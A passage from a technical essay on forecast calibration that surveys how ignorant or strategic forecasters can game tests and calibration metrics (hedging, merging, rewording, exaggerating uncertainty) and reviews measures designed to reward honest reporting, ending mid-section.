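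### Which tests can an ignorant expert pass?

Researchers have studied whether a cleverer test than calibration can expose an ignorant forecaster. They treat the problem as a contest between a tester and someone who claims to know the probabilities of future events. A test takes the forecasts and the outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. Almost all of this work requires that a true expert pass with high probability, say 95%. The test is manipulable if an ignorant forecaster can randomize forecasts so as to pass with about that same probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015), a survey of the field, calls it "strategic hypothesis testing" and describes its starting point as the surprising discovery that an agent can pass by knowing only the test.

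The usual proof treats the contest as a game in which the expert tries to pass the test and nature tries to make the expert fail. If nature first chooses the true probabilities and the expert learns them, the expert can report them and pass with probability 95%, because the test is built to let true experts through. By the minimax theorem, a player who can randomize loses nothing by moving first in games of this kind. So if a test lets true experts through, there must also be a single randomized way of choosing forecasts that lets an ignorant expert pass with probability of about 95%, whatever nature does.

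The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and much of the literature is about which ones. In 2003 Sandroni proved the result for tests that use only the forecasts actually made and reach their verdict on a true expert within a fixed number of observations. In another 2008 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni allowed the tester to wait indefinitely, as long as any rejection came at some finite date and didn't depend on what the expert would have forecast later. For forecasts made one period at a time, Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) dropped the requirement of a finite date. His theorem covers every Borel test, a class that includes practically any rule a tester could write down. The proof shows that a successful strategy exists but doesn't construct one, so passing a complicated test might be hard in practice. Forecast hedging shows that passing a calibration test is easy.

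A tester can make manipulation harder by requiring more from the expert. Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that a non-manipulable test exists if the expert must state a complete theory at the start, giving the probability of every possible future. Such a theory includes forecasts for situations that will never arise and for events that only an infinite record could settle. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed another non-manipulable test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

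But these tests may take a very long time to expose an ignorant expert. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that such an expert can delay rejection past any date it chooses in advance, whatever test the tester uses. A test that stops at a fixed date uses a finite record, so the minimax argument applies to it too. An ignorant expert who plans to stop after 10,000 forecasts can therefore avoid rejection even by a non-manipulable test.

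| Work | What the expert announces | Condition on the test | Can an ignorant expert pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandroni, 2003 | One forecast per period | Accepts a true expert within a fixed number of observations | Yes |
| Olszewski and Sandroni, on future-independent tests | A complete theory | Any rejection comes at a finite date and ignores later forecasts | Yes |
| Shmaya | One forecast per period | Borel | Yes |
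| Dekel and Feinberg; Olszewski and Sandroni | A complete theory | Specially built, with unlimited data | Not on every sequence |
| Olszewski and Sandroni | A complete theory | Any test, with a deadline | Yes, up to the deadline |
| Feinberg and Stewart | One range per period, alongside a true expert | Compares the experts' forecasts | Only for a "small" set of true processes |

Restricting the theories that an expert may propose sometimes helps. The delay result still holds if the permitted theories form a compact set and any mixture of two permitted theories is also permitted. The set of all theories meets these conditions, and so does the much narrower set of theories in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example outside these conditions, in which the tester excludes every theory too close to one particular theory. An ignorant expert can then fail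 within a bounded time, but the tester would also turn away a true expert whose theory was excluded.

Comparing several experts is more promising. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test groups days by the combination of forecasts the experts gave. If one expert repeatedly gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment when another gives 30%, the frequency of rises on those days can't match both forecasts. A true expert always passes in the long run, whatever the others do. So a false expert tested alongside a true one can pass only if, from some point on, it makes nearly the same forecasts. It can't copy them, because the experts announce their forecasts simultaneously.

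Feinberg and Stewart prove that when a true expert is present, any given strategy of a false expert fails for all but a "small" set of true processes. The set is small in a topological sense, which doesn't imply that it is improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni found that a single strategist facing a non-manipulable test can fail on a topologically large set of sequences and still pass with probability close to 1 under any distribution fixed in advance. When the group has no true expert, a stricter version of cross-calibration prevents two false experts from both passing except on a small set of sequences, but it also fails some true experts.

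### Matching an expert's Brier score

Foster and Hart prefer the Brier score as a test of expertise because it includes refinement, which hedging can't supply. Suppose rain nearly always comes in spells of exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can separate days with a 90% chance of rain from days with a 10% chance, which hedging against past errors can't do. The outcomes in each group then have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 if equal numbers of the two kinds of day were grouped together.

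The theorems about tests still apply to the Brier score if the tester sets a pass mark. An expert on fair coins scores 0.25, so the mark must be at least 0.25 for that expert to pass. But anyone can score exactly 0.25 by always saying 50%, so the tester has to compare forecasters instead.

Even that comparison can be gamed if one forecaster can see another's forecasts. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", which means beating a rival's Brier score by at least the calibration part of the rival's score. The calibeater waits for the rival's forecast, then announces how often it has rained on earlier days when the rival gave that same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days when the rival said 70%, the calibeater says 40%. This keeps the rival's grouping of the days and corrects the probability given to each group, without any knowledge of the weather.

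The calibeater can't know the final frequency, so it forecasts the frequency so far. On the i-th day in a group, let e be the difference between the outcome and the average of the earlier outcomes. The forecast then has a squared error of e². Foster and Hart show that the total squared error around the final average is the sum of (1 − 1/i)e² over all the days in the group. Using the average so far instead of the final average therefore adds e²/i on day i, which is at most 1/i. Over n days, these additions total at most 1 + ln n, which grows very slowly.

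If the rival uses K different values, the calibeater's Brier score after T days exceeds the rival's refinement by at most K(1 + ln T)/T. With eleven values, this bound is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. On a short record, the calibeater can score worse than the rival. Suppose it had copied the rival's number the first time each value appeared in the first section's ten-day table, and after that had forecast the running frequency of the event for that value. It would have scored 0.32, against 0.22 for the original forecasts.

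A forecaster can also apply this method to its own intended forecasts. It works out what it would have said, looks up how often the event happened when it would have said the same thing before, and reports that frequency. This is an honest use of the running score, because the correction improves the Brier score in the long run whenever the original forecasts were miscalibrated. The corrected forecasts may still not be perfectly calibrated, because two different original forecasts can be corrected to the same value at different times. Foster and Hart therefore add a randomized version that calibeats the rival and is also calibrated.

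Achieving both properties requires a longer record than calibration alone. According to *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026), a calibration error of ε with an excess loss of only ε² requires a record of order 1/ε³ forecasts. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires a million forecasts. The small improvements of Dagan and colleagues shorten the record needed for calibration alone, but not the record needed for both properties.

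### Other proper scores

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that the same methods work if the tester replaces the Brier score with any other bounded proper score, because if the squared calibration part goes to zero, so does the calibration part under the other score. The theorem does not cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

The losses of people who act on forecasts define a proper score, as with the umbrella in the first section. The calibration part of that score equals their regret, the loss they could have avoided by responding differently to some forecast value. So if the forecasts are calibrated, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 30% will have no regret in the long run, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather. But that person may still carry the umbrella on many dry days that an expert would have identified.

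Calibeating doesn't carry over in the same way, because proper scores can rank the same sortings differently. Foster and Hart compare two perfectly calibrated forecasters over ten days, five of them rainy. The first says 20% on five days and 80% on the other five. The second says 50% on six days and correctly says 0% or 100% on the other four. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better. The first has the better spherical score, another bounded proper rule, at 0.1754 against 0.1757.

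The simple running-frequency method still calibeats under every proper score whose penalties change gradually with the forecast. To cover all bounded proper scores, Foster and Hart use a randomized method that groups days by the combination of the rival's forecast and its own. Their example also qualifies the advice to judge experts by the Brier score. When two calibrated forecasters sort the days differently, which one is better can depend on the decisions people will make with the forecasts, so a tester who knows those decisions should choose a score that matches them.

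## Gaming calibration without feedback: merged forecasts and chosen groupings

Error cancelling, forecast hedging and calibeating all depend on seeing some outcomes before making the remaining forecasts. In the batch setting, the forecaster sees no outcomes until every forecast is made. For example, a doctor who estimates the cancer risk of 1,000 patients before any biopsy result arrives can't adjust later estimates to make up for a run of bad luck. Even so, honest estimates often don't give the lowest calibration error, because the doctor still decides which patients get the same number, and so which errors can offset each other.

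### Saying 50% to everything

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster who knows them never uses the same number twice, so each forecast forms its own group, as with the varied coins in the second section. Each forecast differs from its outcome by at least 1/3, so the ECE can't fall below 1/3 however long the record, and it averages 0.48. A forecaster who says 50% every time has a single group, whose gap comes only from chance and shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, the gap averages 0.013.

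Analysts usually put similar forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event. This helps the honest forecaster, but not enough to match one who always says 50% and so fills only one bin. When T forecasts are spread over k bins, each bin holds about T/k of them, and chance produces a typical gap of order √(k/T) in each. The gaps don't cancel, because the ECE uses their absolute values. For 1,000 forecasts, the order is √(10/1,000) = 0.10 with ten bins and √(1/1,000) = 0.032 with one. For events near 50%, the expected errors are about 0.4 times these figures.

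| Forecasts (1,000 events) | ECE, exact values | ECE, ten bins between 1/3 and 2/3 | ECE, ten bins between 0 and 1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.48 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.241 |
| 50% every time | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| 52% every time | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.250 |

Bins that cover the whole scale give the honest forecaster a lower error only because the forecasts fall in four of them. The last row shows the clearest problem with the ECE. Someone who always says 52% is two points too high on average, yet has a lower expected error than the honest forecaster.

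The squared version of the binned error shows where the advantage comes from. In a bin of n honest forecasts, luck produces an average squared gap of about 0.24/n. The measure weights that gap by the bin's share of the record, n/T, so every bin adds about 0.24/T, whatever its size, and ten bins add ten times as much error as one. Hartline and colleagues trace the problem to the division by bin size, and their averaged two-bin measure, described in the next section, omits that division.

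### Who chooses the bins?

Using fewer bins reduces the penalty for honest forecasts but hides real errors. Suppose events given 52% happen 58% of the time, and events given 58% happen 52% of the time. If both are equally common, a bin from 50% to 60% shows no gap. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the forecasts or events, so no choice of bins is neutral.

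The number of bins can decide which of two models looks better. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures in 100 categories, and saved many versions of each during training. They recalibrated every version in the usual way and measured its calibration error on 5,000 test images. For versions of one small network, the relation between calibration error and accuracy reversed when they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000. A developer who chooses the number of bins after seeing the results can therefore also choose the ranking. Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to measures that reward misreporting, and they found more stable rankings under the truthful measures they built.

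### Why averaging never looks worse

Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing each forecast in any list with the average of the whole list can't raise the ECE, the binned ECE, the smooth calibration error or the distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes are.

Merging can't raise the ECE because it keeps the total of the forecasts the same and lets a surplus of events in one group offset a shortfall in another. The absolute value of the combined error is never more than the sum of the groups' absolute errors. The smooth calibration error lets the assessor choose the weights, including equal weights for every forecast. With equal weights, the original list already has the whole error of the merged list, so its smooth calibration error can't be lower. Any perfectly calibrated list has an average equal to the overall frequency of the event. The distance from calibration is therefore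 at least the gap between the forecasts' average and that frequency, and for the merged list it is exactly that gap.

Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two events whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. The table gives their figures for the smooth calibration error and adds the ECE.

| Outcomes | Probability | ECE, honest | Smooth error, honest | Either measure, 50% for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
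| Neither happens | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both happen | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the likelier one happens | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Only the less likely one happens | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.375 | 0.234 | 0.188 |

An honest forecaster never gets a lower ECE than one who merges forecasts. Merging doesn't lower the ECE when all the errors are in the same direction, as in the first section's ten-day record, where forecasting 50% every day would also have given an ECE of 0.10.

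A forecaster can produce the same pattern without meaning to. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of measuring a language model's confidence on 842 questions, 28% of which were answered correctly. After recalibration, the models' stated confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near 28%, and in nine of ten test conditions it never exceeded 50%. A signal based on consensus in the models' behaviour had a worse ECE but separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The consensus signal's refinement works out to 0.139, against 0.171 for stated confidence, and it had the lowest Brier score.

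### What the running score adds

Merging leaves the luck in the overall average untouched. To remove that as well, a forecaster must see outcomes and respond to them.

The running score also lets a forecaster report honestly until lying would improve its score. Gokul and colleagues imagine a forecaster that uses the cover-up from the second section only after an extreme run of luck, such as ten tails in ten flips, and otherwise reports honestly. It does at least as well as an honest forecaster in every case. In the batch setting, it would have to commit to the lie before the flips, which would usually worsen its score. This difference is why the impossibility result for sequences doesn't apply to batches of independent events, which have measures that are complete, sound and exactly truthful.

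### Choosing what to state

People who publish predictions often choose between a statement and its negation. Suppose someone gives three statements a 50% chance and all three turn out false. Their record at 50% is zero out of three, which looks overconfident. If they had phrased each statement the other way round, the same beliefs and events would have given a record of three out of three. A result at 50% therefore means little unless a rule fixes the phrasing in advance.

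A forecaster who can negate statements before publishing them can produce a calibrated 50% group without any knowledge. If a coin toss decides whether to negate a statement that has probability q, the resulting statement is true with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 50% for every q. Other values require some knowledge. Negating a fraction f of statements that are each 80% likely gives an expected success rate of 0.8(1 − f) + 0.2f, so negating one in six produces a group that looks calibrated at 70%. These statements can only give expected rates from 20% to 80%, but statements the forecaster is certain about can give rates from 0% to 100%. For example, a forecaster who is sure that twenty named bridges will stand until Friday can predict that five will collapse and the other fifteen will stand, put 75% on all twenty predictions, and get exactly fifteen right. The ECE is zero, but the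 Brier score is 0.19, when reporting the forecaster's real beliefs would have given roughly zero.

A subtler method is to reword the events, which requires no false report. Suppose 100 events given 70% happen 60 times, and 100 events given 30% happen 20 times. Every forecast is ten points too high, so the ECE is 0.10. If the forecaster rewords each of the less likely events as "this will not happen", its probability becomes 70%. Of those statements, 80 are true, so the combined group has 140 true statements out of 200, exactly 70%, and the ECE is zero. Rewording every statement so that its probability is at least 50% can never raise the ECE, for the same reason that merging can't. The Brier score is 0.21 under either wording.

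One remedy is to phrase each statement so that its stated probability is above a common baseline, such as a betting price. Giving a 50% chance that a share price will end the year within a two-dollar range is then a bold claim, and getting half of such claims right is impressive. But many questions have no agreed baseline. Weather services avoid the problem because they always state the probability of rain rather than of no rain.

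A classifier picks one answer out of many, and the usual measure checks only the confidence in that answer. Lu and colleagues point out that the classifier can therefore lower its error by changing the answer. Suppose a picture has a 50% chance of showing a cat. The classifier could instead name a category it considers 2% likely and state a confidence of 2%. It would still be calibrated, but the variance of the outcome would fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, so luck would add less to the squared error. Lu and colleagues remove the incentive by adding a small penalty for wrong answers.

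### Exaggerating uncertainty

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) measures forecasts by the regret of people who act on them. The umbrella carrier with threshold t loses t on a dry day with the umbrella and 1 − t on a wet day without it. That person's regret is their total loss over the record minus the loss from always carrying the umbrella or never carrying it, whichever is lower. U-calibration is the largest regret over all decision makers whose gains and losses stay within fixed bounds. Checking only people with umbrella-like thresholds is enough to determine it to within a factor of two.

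*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that a forecaster can lower this measure by pretending to know less than it does. Suppose 100 days have a 20% chance of rain and another 100 have an 80% chance. By bad luck, it rains on 24 of the drier days. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 21% loses 0.79 on each rainy day without it and 0.21 on each dry day with it. This person trusted the honest 20% forecasts, left the umbrella at home on those days, and lost 24 × 0.79 = 18.96. With the umbrella, they would have lost only 76 × 0.21 = 15.96, so their regret is 3. Honest forecasts typically lead to some regret of order √T over T days.

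If the forecaster says 40% and 60% instead, the person with the 21% threshold carries the umbrella every day and has no regret. Someone with a 41% threshold leaves it at home on the drier days, but would regret that only if it rained on more than 41 of them. With 200 days, the chance that anyone has regret is below one in a thousand, and it falls exponentially as the record grows.

These forecasts are worse for real people. Someone with a threshold of 30% now carries an umbrella on the drier days, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on each of those days, compared with 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 under honest forecasts. U-calibration does not detect this loss because it compares people only with those who do the same thing every day. The ECE would detect it, rising from about 0.03 to 0.20.

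### Tiny differences that change a decision

Qiao and Zhao identify another source of dishonesty, the sudden switch at a threshold. In their example, the probability starts at 50% and moves up slightly after each event that happens and down after each that doesn't, with every step half the size of the last. If the first step is half a point and the outcomes are yes, no, no, yes, the true probabilities are 50%, 50.5%, 50.25% and 50.125%, and the final value is 50.1875%. Both forecasts below that value preceded events that happened, and both above it preceded events that didn't. Because the steps halve, every possible sequence has this pattern. A person whose threshold equals the final value therefore makes the wrong choice every time, and the honest forecaster's average U-calibration error never shrinks. Always saying 50% reduces it to order 1/√T if the steps are small enough.

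This differs from error cancelling because the dishonest forecaster has no past error to repair and can ignore the outcomes. The honest forecaster must follow them to know the next probability. The honest forecaster's error is large on every sequence, so it isn't due to luck. Qiao and Zhao prove that any complete measure that limits every decision maker's regret has this flaw.

I don't think it matters much outside the theory. After twenty steps the probabilities differ by less than a millionth, and the problem disappears if the forecaster rounds to the nearest percentage point. Adding random noise to the probabilities removes most of it too, and Qiao and Zhao use this to justify their own measure, subsampled step calibration. Neither rounding nor noise removes the incentive to exaggerate uncertainty.

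### What each method hides

| Method | What the forecaster must know | What readers lose | Effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging all forecasts | The average of its own forecasts | Every difference between events | Rises by the variance of the merged probabilities |
| Negating at random and saying 50% | Nothing | Whatever the forecaster knew | Rises to 0.25 |
| Rewording to 50% or more | Nothing | Whether forecasts run too high or too low | None |
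| Naming an unlikely answer | An answer that is probably wrong | The best answer | Improves, if it covers only the stated confidence |
| Exaggerating uncertainty | Which events are likely and which unlikely | How far apart they are | Rises from 0.16 to 0.20 in the example |
| Ignoring tiny differences | That all the probabilities are near 50% | Almost nothing | Almost none |

A rise in the Brier score reveals merging only if someone knows what the honest score would have been. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, merging adds 0.009 to the score, about three times the chance variation over 1,000 forecasts. A rival who answered the same questions honestly would therefore probably score visibly better. Without a rival, the merged score of 0.250 could also be that of an honest forecaster predicting fair coin flips. Merging is easier to detect in the list of forecasts, because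 a doctor who gives 1,000 different patients the same risk has plainly not told them apart.

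## Calibration measures designed to reward honesty

The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because it still penalizes correct forecasts no matter how long the record is. The smooth calibration error is complete and sound but not truthful, and a measure that always equals zero is truthful and complete but not sound.

Haghtalab and colleagues consider a simple remedy: adding 1/√T to the smooth calibration error. This raises every forecaster's score by the same amount, so a strategic forecaster can't beat an honest one by more than a constant factor. But the absolute gain from lying is as large as before. The added term also penalizes a forecaster who correctly gives every event 0% or 100%, and who should score zero.

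### Counting a random half of the record

Their own proposal is the subsampled smooth calibration error, or SSCE. For each forecast, the assessor tosses a fair coin to decide whether it counts, and then computes the smooth calibration error of the forecasts that do. The SSCE is the average result over all possible coin tosses:

SSCE = (1/T) × average over y of [maximum over f of the sum of y(t) × f(p(t)) × (x(t) − p(t))].

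Here p(t) is the forecast, x(t) is the outcome (1 or 0), and y(t) is 1 if the forecast counts and 0 if it doesn't. f are the slowly changing weights from the second section.

A new error cancels an old one only if both count. Suppose each block contains a coin flip, an event that cannot happen and an event that must happen. If the coin lands heads, the strategic forecaster says 50% for the impossible event. The flip then has an error of +0.5 and the false report has an error of −0.5. With probability 1/2, the two errors both count or both drop out, and the block adds nothing. With probability 1/4, only the flip counts and the block adds +0.5. With probability 1/4, only the false report counts and the block adds −0.5.

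An honest forecaster faces the same odds. Its flip drops out with probability 1/2 and otherwise adds +0.5 or −0.5, depending on how the coin landed. Over 100 blocks, both forecasters therefore have an expected SSCE of about 0.0094, which means lying gives no advantage.

A cover-up that waits until all the flips are over still lowers the expected SSCE. An honest forecaster's SSCE has two equal sources of variance, the random outcomes of the flips and the random selection of which forecasts count. The cover-up removes only the first. With 100 flips and 200 certain events, it lowers the expected SSCE from 0.0094 to about 0.0069, and the reduction approaches 29% on longer records. Under the ordinary smooth calibration error, the same cover-up removes the whole error.

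Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected SSCE is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy can achieve. This holds for every sequence of events, even when an event's probability depends on earlier outcomes. The proof compares the expected SSCE of the honest forecaster and of the best strategy with the same quantity, which is roughly the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all events, where p is each event's probability.

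- No strategy can get far below that quantity. Whatever the forecaster reports, the outcome differs from the report by at least 0.5 with a probability of at least p(1 − p). Each such miss may or may not count, and no later report can remove that uncertainty.
- An honest forecaster doesn't rise far above it, because its errors add up like the steps of a random walk. The difficult case is one in which, say, the coin flips stop as soon as heads are well ahead. The proof handles this by dividing the record into stretches with twice as much variance each time and bounding the error in each stretch separately.

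The constants in the proof multiply to more than 100,000. The theorem therefore shows that the honest error and the best possible error shrink at the same rate, but it is little guide to how much a forecaster could reduce the error on a real record by forecasting dishonestly. The 29% in the example is a better indication, though other sequences may allow more.

The SSCE averages over every possible subset, so the assessor can publish the running score and doesn't have to keep any coin tosses secret. If the assessor instead drew a single subset and published the running error on it, the forecaster could work out which errors counted and cancel them.

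The guarantee fails if the forecasts influence the events. In a counterexample from the same paper, the first event is a fair coin flip. If the forecaster gives it a 0% chance, none of the later events happen. Otherwise, each later event is another fair flip. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and has an expected total error of order √T, while a forecaster who always says 0% is wrong at most once. The example is contrived, as Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge, but a milder version arises whenever forecasters can make the events they forecast more predictable. For example, if a manager forecasts a missed deadline and the company cancels the project as a result, the manager has no more uncertain deadlines to forecast.

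### Two bins and independent outcomes

In the batch setting, where every forecast comes before any outcome, Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB, splits the forecasts at a boundary q into those below q and those at or above it. In each bin, the assessor adds up the reports minus the outcomes and squares the total. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all boundaries between 0 and 1:

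ATB = average over q of (1/T²) × [(sum of r − y where r < q)² + (sum of r − y where r ≥ q)²].

The proof takes a few lines. Let the true probabilities be p and suppose that the outcomes are independent. For any group of forecasts,

expected value of (sum of r − y)² = (sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p),

because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. Adding the two bins gives the last term for every event exactly once, wherever the boundary falls and however the forecaster has arranged its reports. The expected ATB is therefore a part that is zero for honest reports and never negative, plus the sum of p(1 − p) divided by T², which the forecaster can't change.

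This formula resembles the one for the expected Brier loss in the first section, but here the part due to chance is at most 1/(4T), so it shrinks toward zero as the record grows. Unlike the usual binned error, the ATB doesn't divide by bin size, so merging forecasts can't reduce the part due to chance.

The table returns to 1,000 events with probabilities drawn evenly from between 1/3 and 2/3.

| Forecasts | ECE, ten bins between 1/3 and 2/3 | ATB |
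|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.039 | 0.00024 |
| 50% every time | 0.013 | 0.00025 |
| 52% every time | 0.022 | 0.00065 |

The honest forecaster ranks last under the ECE but first under the ATB. Its lead over a forecaster who always says 50% is small, and would disappear if the true probabilities averaged exactly 50%. Any list of reports that is calibrated against the true probabilities gets the same expected ATB as the truth, so merging can tie with honesty but no longer beats it. Because honesty is only one of several best strategies, the ATB gives a doctor no reason to distinguish between patients.

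The argument works for any rule that sorts forecasts into bins by their reported values, but most such rules give poor measures. With a single bin, the assessor checks only whether the forecasts were right on average. Hartline and colleagues prove that averaging over all two-bin splits detects every kind of miscalibration. This average, the ATB, is at least 2/9 of the square of the smooth calibration error and at most six times that error. It is also quicker to compute than the smooth calibration error, because a program needs to sort the forecasts only once.

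A more familiar rule, binning by rank, also qualifies. The analyst sorts the forecasts, breaks ties at random, and puts the same number in each bin. Because every bin is the same size, dividing by bin size does no harm, and the squared binned error becomes truthful. An analyst who already uses equal-width bins could switch with very little work.

The exact guarantee requires independent outcomes, even when nobody sees an outcome early. Suppose two towns share a storm track, so it rains in both or in neither, each with probability 1/2. Honest forecasts of 50% for both towns give an ATB of 0.25 whatever happens, because the two errors always have the same sign and fall in the same bin. Forecasting 25% for one town and 75% for the other puts the errors in different bins for half of all boundaries, which lowers the ATB to 0.203 in either case. Elections and markets often produce linked outcomes,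 so the guarantee covers fewer batches than it may seem to.

### Forecasts that feed decisions

Neither of these measures limits the regret of people who act on the forecasts. U-calibration does, but it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao replace it with the step calibration error. For a threshold α, the assessor takes all forecasts of α or less and adds up the outcomes minus the forecasts. The step calibration error is the largest absolute total over all thresholds, here divided by T:

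step calibration error = (1/T) × maximum over α of |sum of x(t) − p(t) where p(t) ≤ α|.

This protects decision makers, such as someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is at least α. They leave it at home on the N days with lower forecasts, and it rains on X of those days. Their regret for not having carried it is X − αN. Every forecast on those days was below α, so the regret is smaller than X minus the sum of the forecasts, which is one of the totals that the assessor checks. In the previous section's example, the person with a 21% threshold had a regret of 3, and the total for the days with a 20% forecast is 24 − 20 = 4.

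The absolute value removes the reward for exaggeration. If the forecaster says 40% on days with a 20% chance of rain, it rains on about 20 of 100 such days, while the forecasts imply 40. Nobody regrets leaving an umbrella at home on those days, so U-calibration is zero, but the total is about −20, with an absolute value of about 20.

To stop cover-ups as well, Qiao and Zhao average the step calibration error over random halves of the record, as in the SSCE. In the same 200-day example, the expected subsampled error is about 0.02 for honest forecasts and 0.05 for forecasts of 40% and 60%.

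If the events are independent and their probabilities are fixed in advance, honest reporting is within a constant factor of the best strategy. When the days are sorted by true probability, the total gains one day's error at a time as α rises, so the honest forecaster's step error is the greatest distance that a random walk reaches from its starting point. The walk's final distance from that point is of the same order, and no strategy can avoid an error of that order once the assessor subsamples.

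When probabilities depend on earlier outcomes, the tiny halving steps of the previous section defeat every complete measure that limits all regret, including this one. Qiao and Zhao get around this by assuming that each probability contains some random noise of width c. Honest reporting is then within a factor of order √log(1/c) of the best strategy, plus a term that grows only like a power of log(T/c). Ignoring constants, the factor rises only from about 2 for noise of one percentage point to about 4 for noise of one part in a million. The assumption seems mild because real probabilities depend on so many small influences.

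### Shading a report by the visible error

If exact truthfulness is possible in a batch, why do the sequential measures only approximate it? The ATB shows what goes wrong. Consider a single bin in which past reports minus past outcomes add up to D, and suppose the forecaster can see D. It now reports r for an event with probability p. The expected squared total is

expected value of (D + r − y)² = (D + r − p)² + p(1 − p),

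which is lowest at r = p − D. A forecaster whose past reports were too high by 0.2 in total should therefore report 20 percentage points less than it believes. Before any outcome is known, the expected value of D is zero for honest reports and there is nothing to correct. After the outcomes arrive, D is a known number, and the best report depends on it.

With the full ATB, the incentive to misreport is weaker, because a changed report may fall in a different bin from the errors it is meant to offset. Suppose a forecaster said 50% for two fair coin flips and both landed heads, so that D is −1. The third and final flip is also fair. Reporting 50% again gives an expected ATB of 0.139, but reporting 83% gives the minimum, 0.102.

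### No sequential measure is exactly truthful

Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no complete and sound sequential measure can avoid this. On every sufficiently long record, there are events for which some strategy beats honest reporting, even if all the events are independent and the forecaster knows every probability from the start.

The easy case is a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Suppose n fair coin flips are followed by n events that are certain to happen. With probability 2^(−n), every flip comes up 0. An honest forecaster's record then has n forecasts of 50% for events that didn't happen and n forecasts of 100% for events that did, so the 50% group looks badly calibrated. A strategic forecaster reports honestly unless every flip comes up 0, in which case it says 50% for each of the certain events. Its record then has 2n forecasts of 50%, exactly half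 for events that happened.

A complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error than the first, at least when n is large. The two forecasters make identical reports in every other case, so the strategic one has the lower expected error. With ten flips and the ECE, the unlucky run has a probability of 1/1,024 and the lie lowers the error in that run from 0.25 to 0, which reduces the expected error by 0.00024.

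The general proof must also cover measures that depend on the order of the forecasts, such as one that gives later forecasts more weight. Gokul and colleagues compare two ways of producing a record at random, without yet asking who would make such forecasts.

| Source | Half the time | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | says 50%, event doesn't happen | says 50%, event happens |
| Miscalibrated | says 50%, event doesn't happen | says 100%, event happens |

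For a long enough record of T forecasts, completeness and soundness imply that the miscalibrated source has a higher expected error than the calibrated one. The difference is the distinguishing gap, Δ. Replacing the calibrated source's forecasts with the miscalibrated source's, one at a time from first to last, raises the expected error by Δ in total, so at least one replacement raises it by Δ/T or more.

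Suppose this is the switch at position m. The two sources differ only when event m happens, in which case one forecasts 50% and the other 100%. So there must be some history of the first m − 1 forecasts after which, if event m happens, reporting 50% leads to a lower expected error than reporting 100%.

That history can be used to construct a sequence of events on which a strategic forecaster outperforms an honest one. Each event before m is a fair coin flip if the history has a 50% forecast there, and certain to happen if it has a 100% forecast. Event m is certain to happen, and all later events are fair flips. The honest forecaster says 100% for event m. The strategic forecaster does the same unless the earlier outcomes exactly match the history, in which case it says 50%. It scores better in that case and no worse in any other.

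The match has a probability of at least 2^(1−T), and the gain when it occurs is at least 2Δ/T, so the expected gain is at least

2^(2−T)/T × Δ.

For T = 20, this is Δ divided by about 5.2 million. Under the ECE, Δ is about 0.16, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.00000003. The ECE allows far larger gains, as the cover-ups showed, but the bound applies to every complete and sound measure.

The gain halves with each extra forecast because the coins are fair. If the repeated forecast is a small probability q instead of 50%, a long run of events that don't happen is much less rare, and each extra forecast multiplies the gain by a factor closer to 1 − q. On long records, the gain must therefore shrink more slowly than any fixed exponential rate.

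An appendix to the same paper gives a second argument that applies to measures that are truthful even when events depend on each other. If every event has a 75% chance of happening, the expected error of someone who always says 50% is at most three times that of someone who always says 75%, however long the record. If the honest forecaster's error goes to zero, the other's must too, so the measure isn't sound. The Brier score stays well within this limit, at 0.25 for the 50% forecaster and 0.1875 for the honest one, because the honest forecaster's error never goes to zero.

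Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts, *No perfectly truthful sequential calibration measure* and *Characterizing perfect truthfulness in continuous online calibration*. According to Gokul and colleagues, these results rule out measures that reward honesty for every joint distribution of events. Their own main theorem rules out even measures that are only required to reward honesty when events are independent.

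### Making the incentive tiny

The strategy in the proof helps only after an extremely unlikely run of outcomes, which suggests that a good measure could leave almost nothing to gain from lying. Gokul and colleagues show how to build such a measure from an existing calibration measure in two steps.

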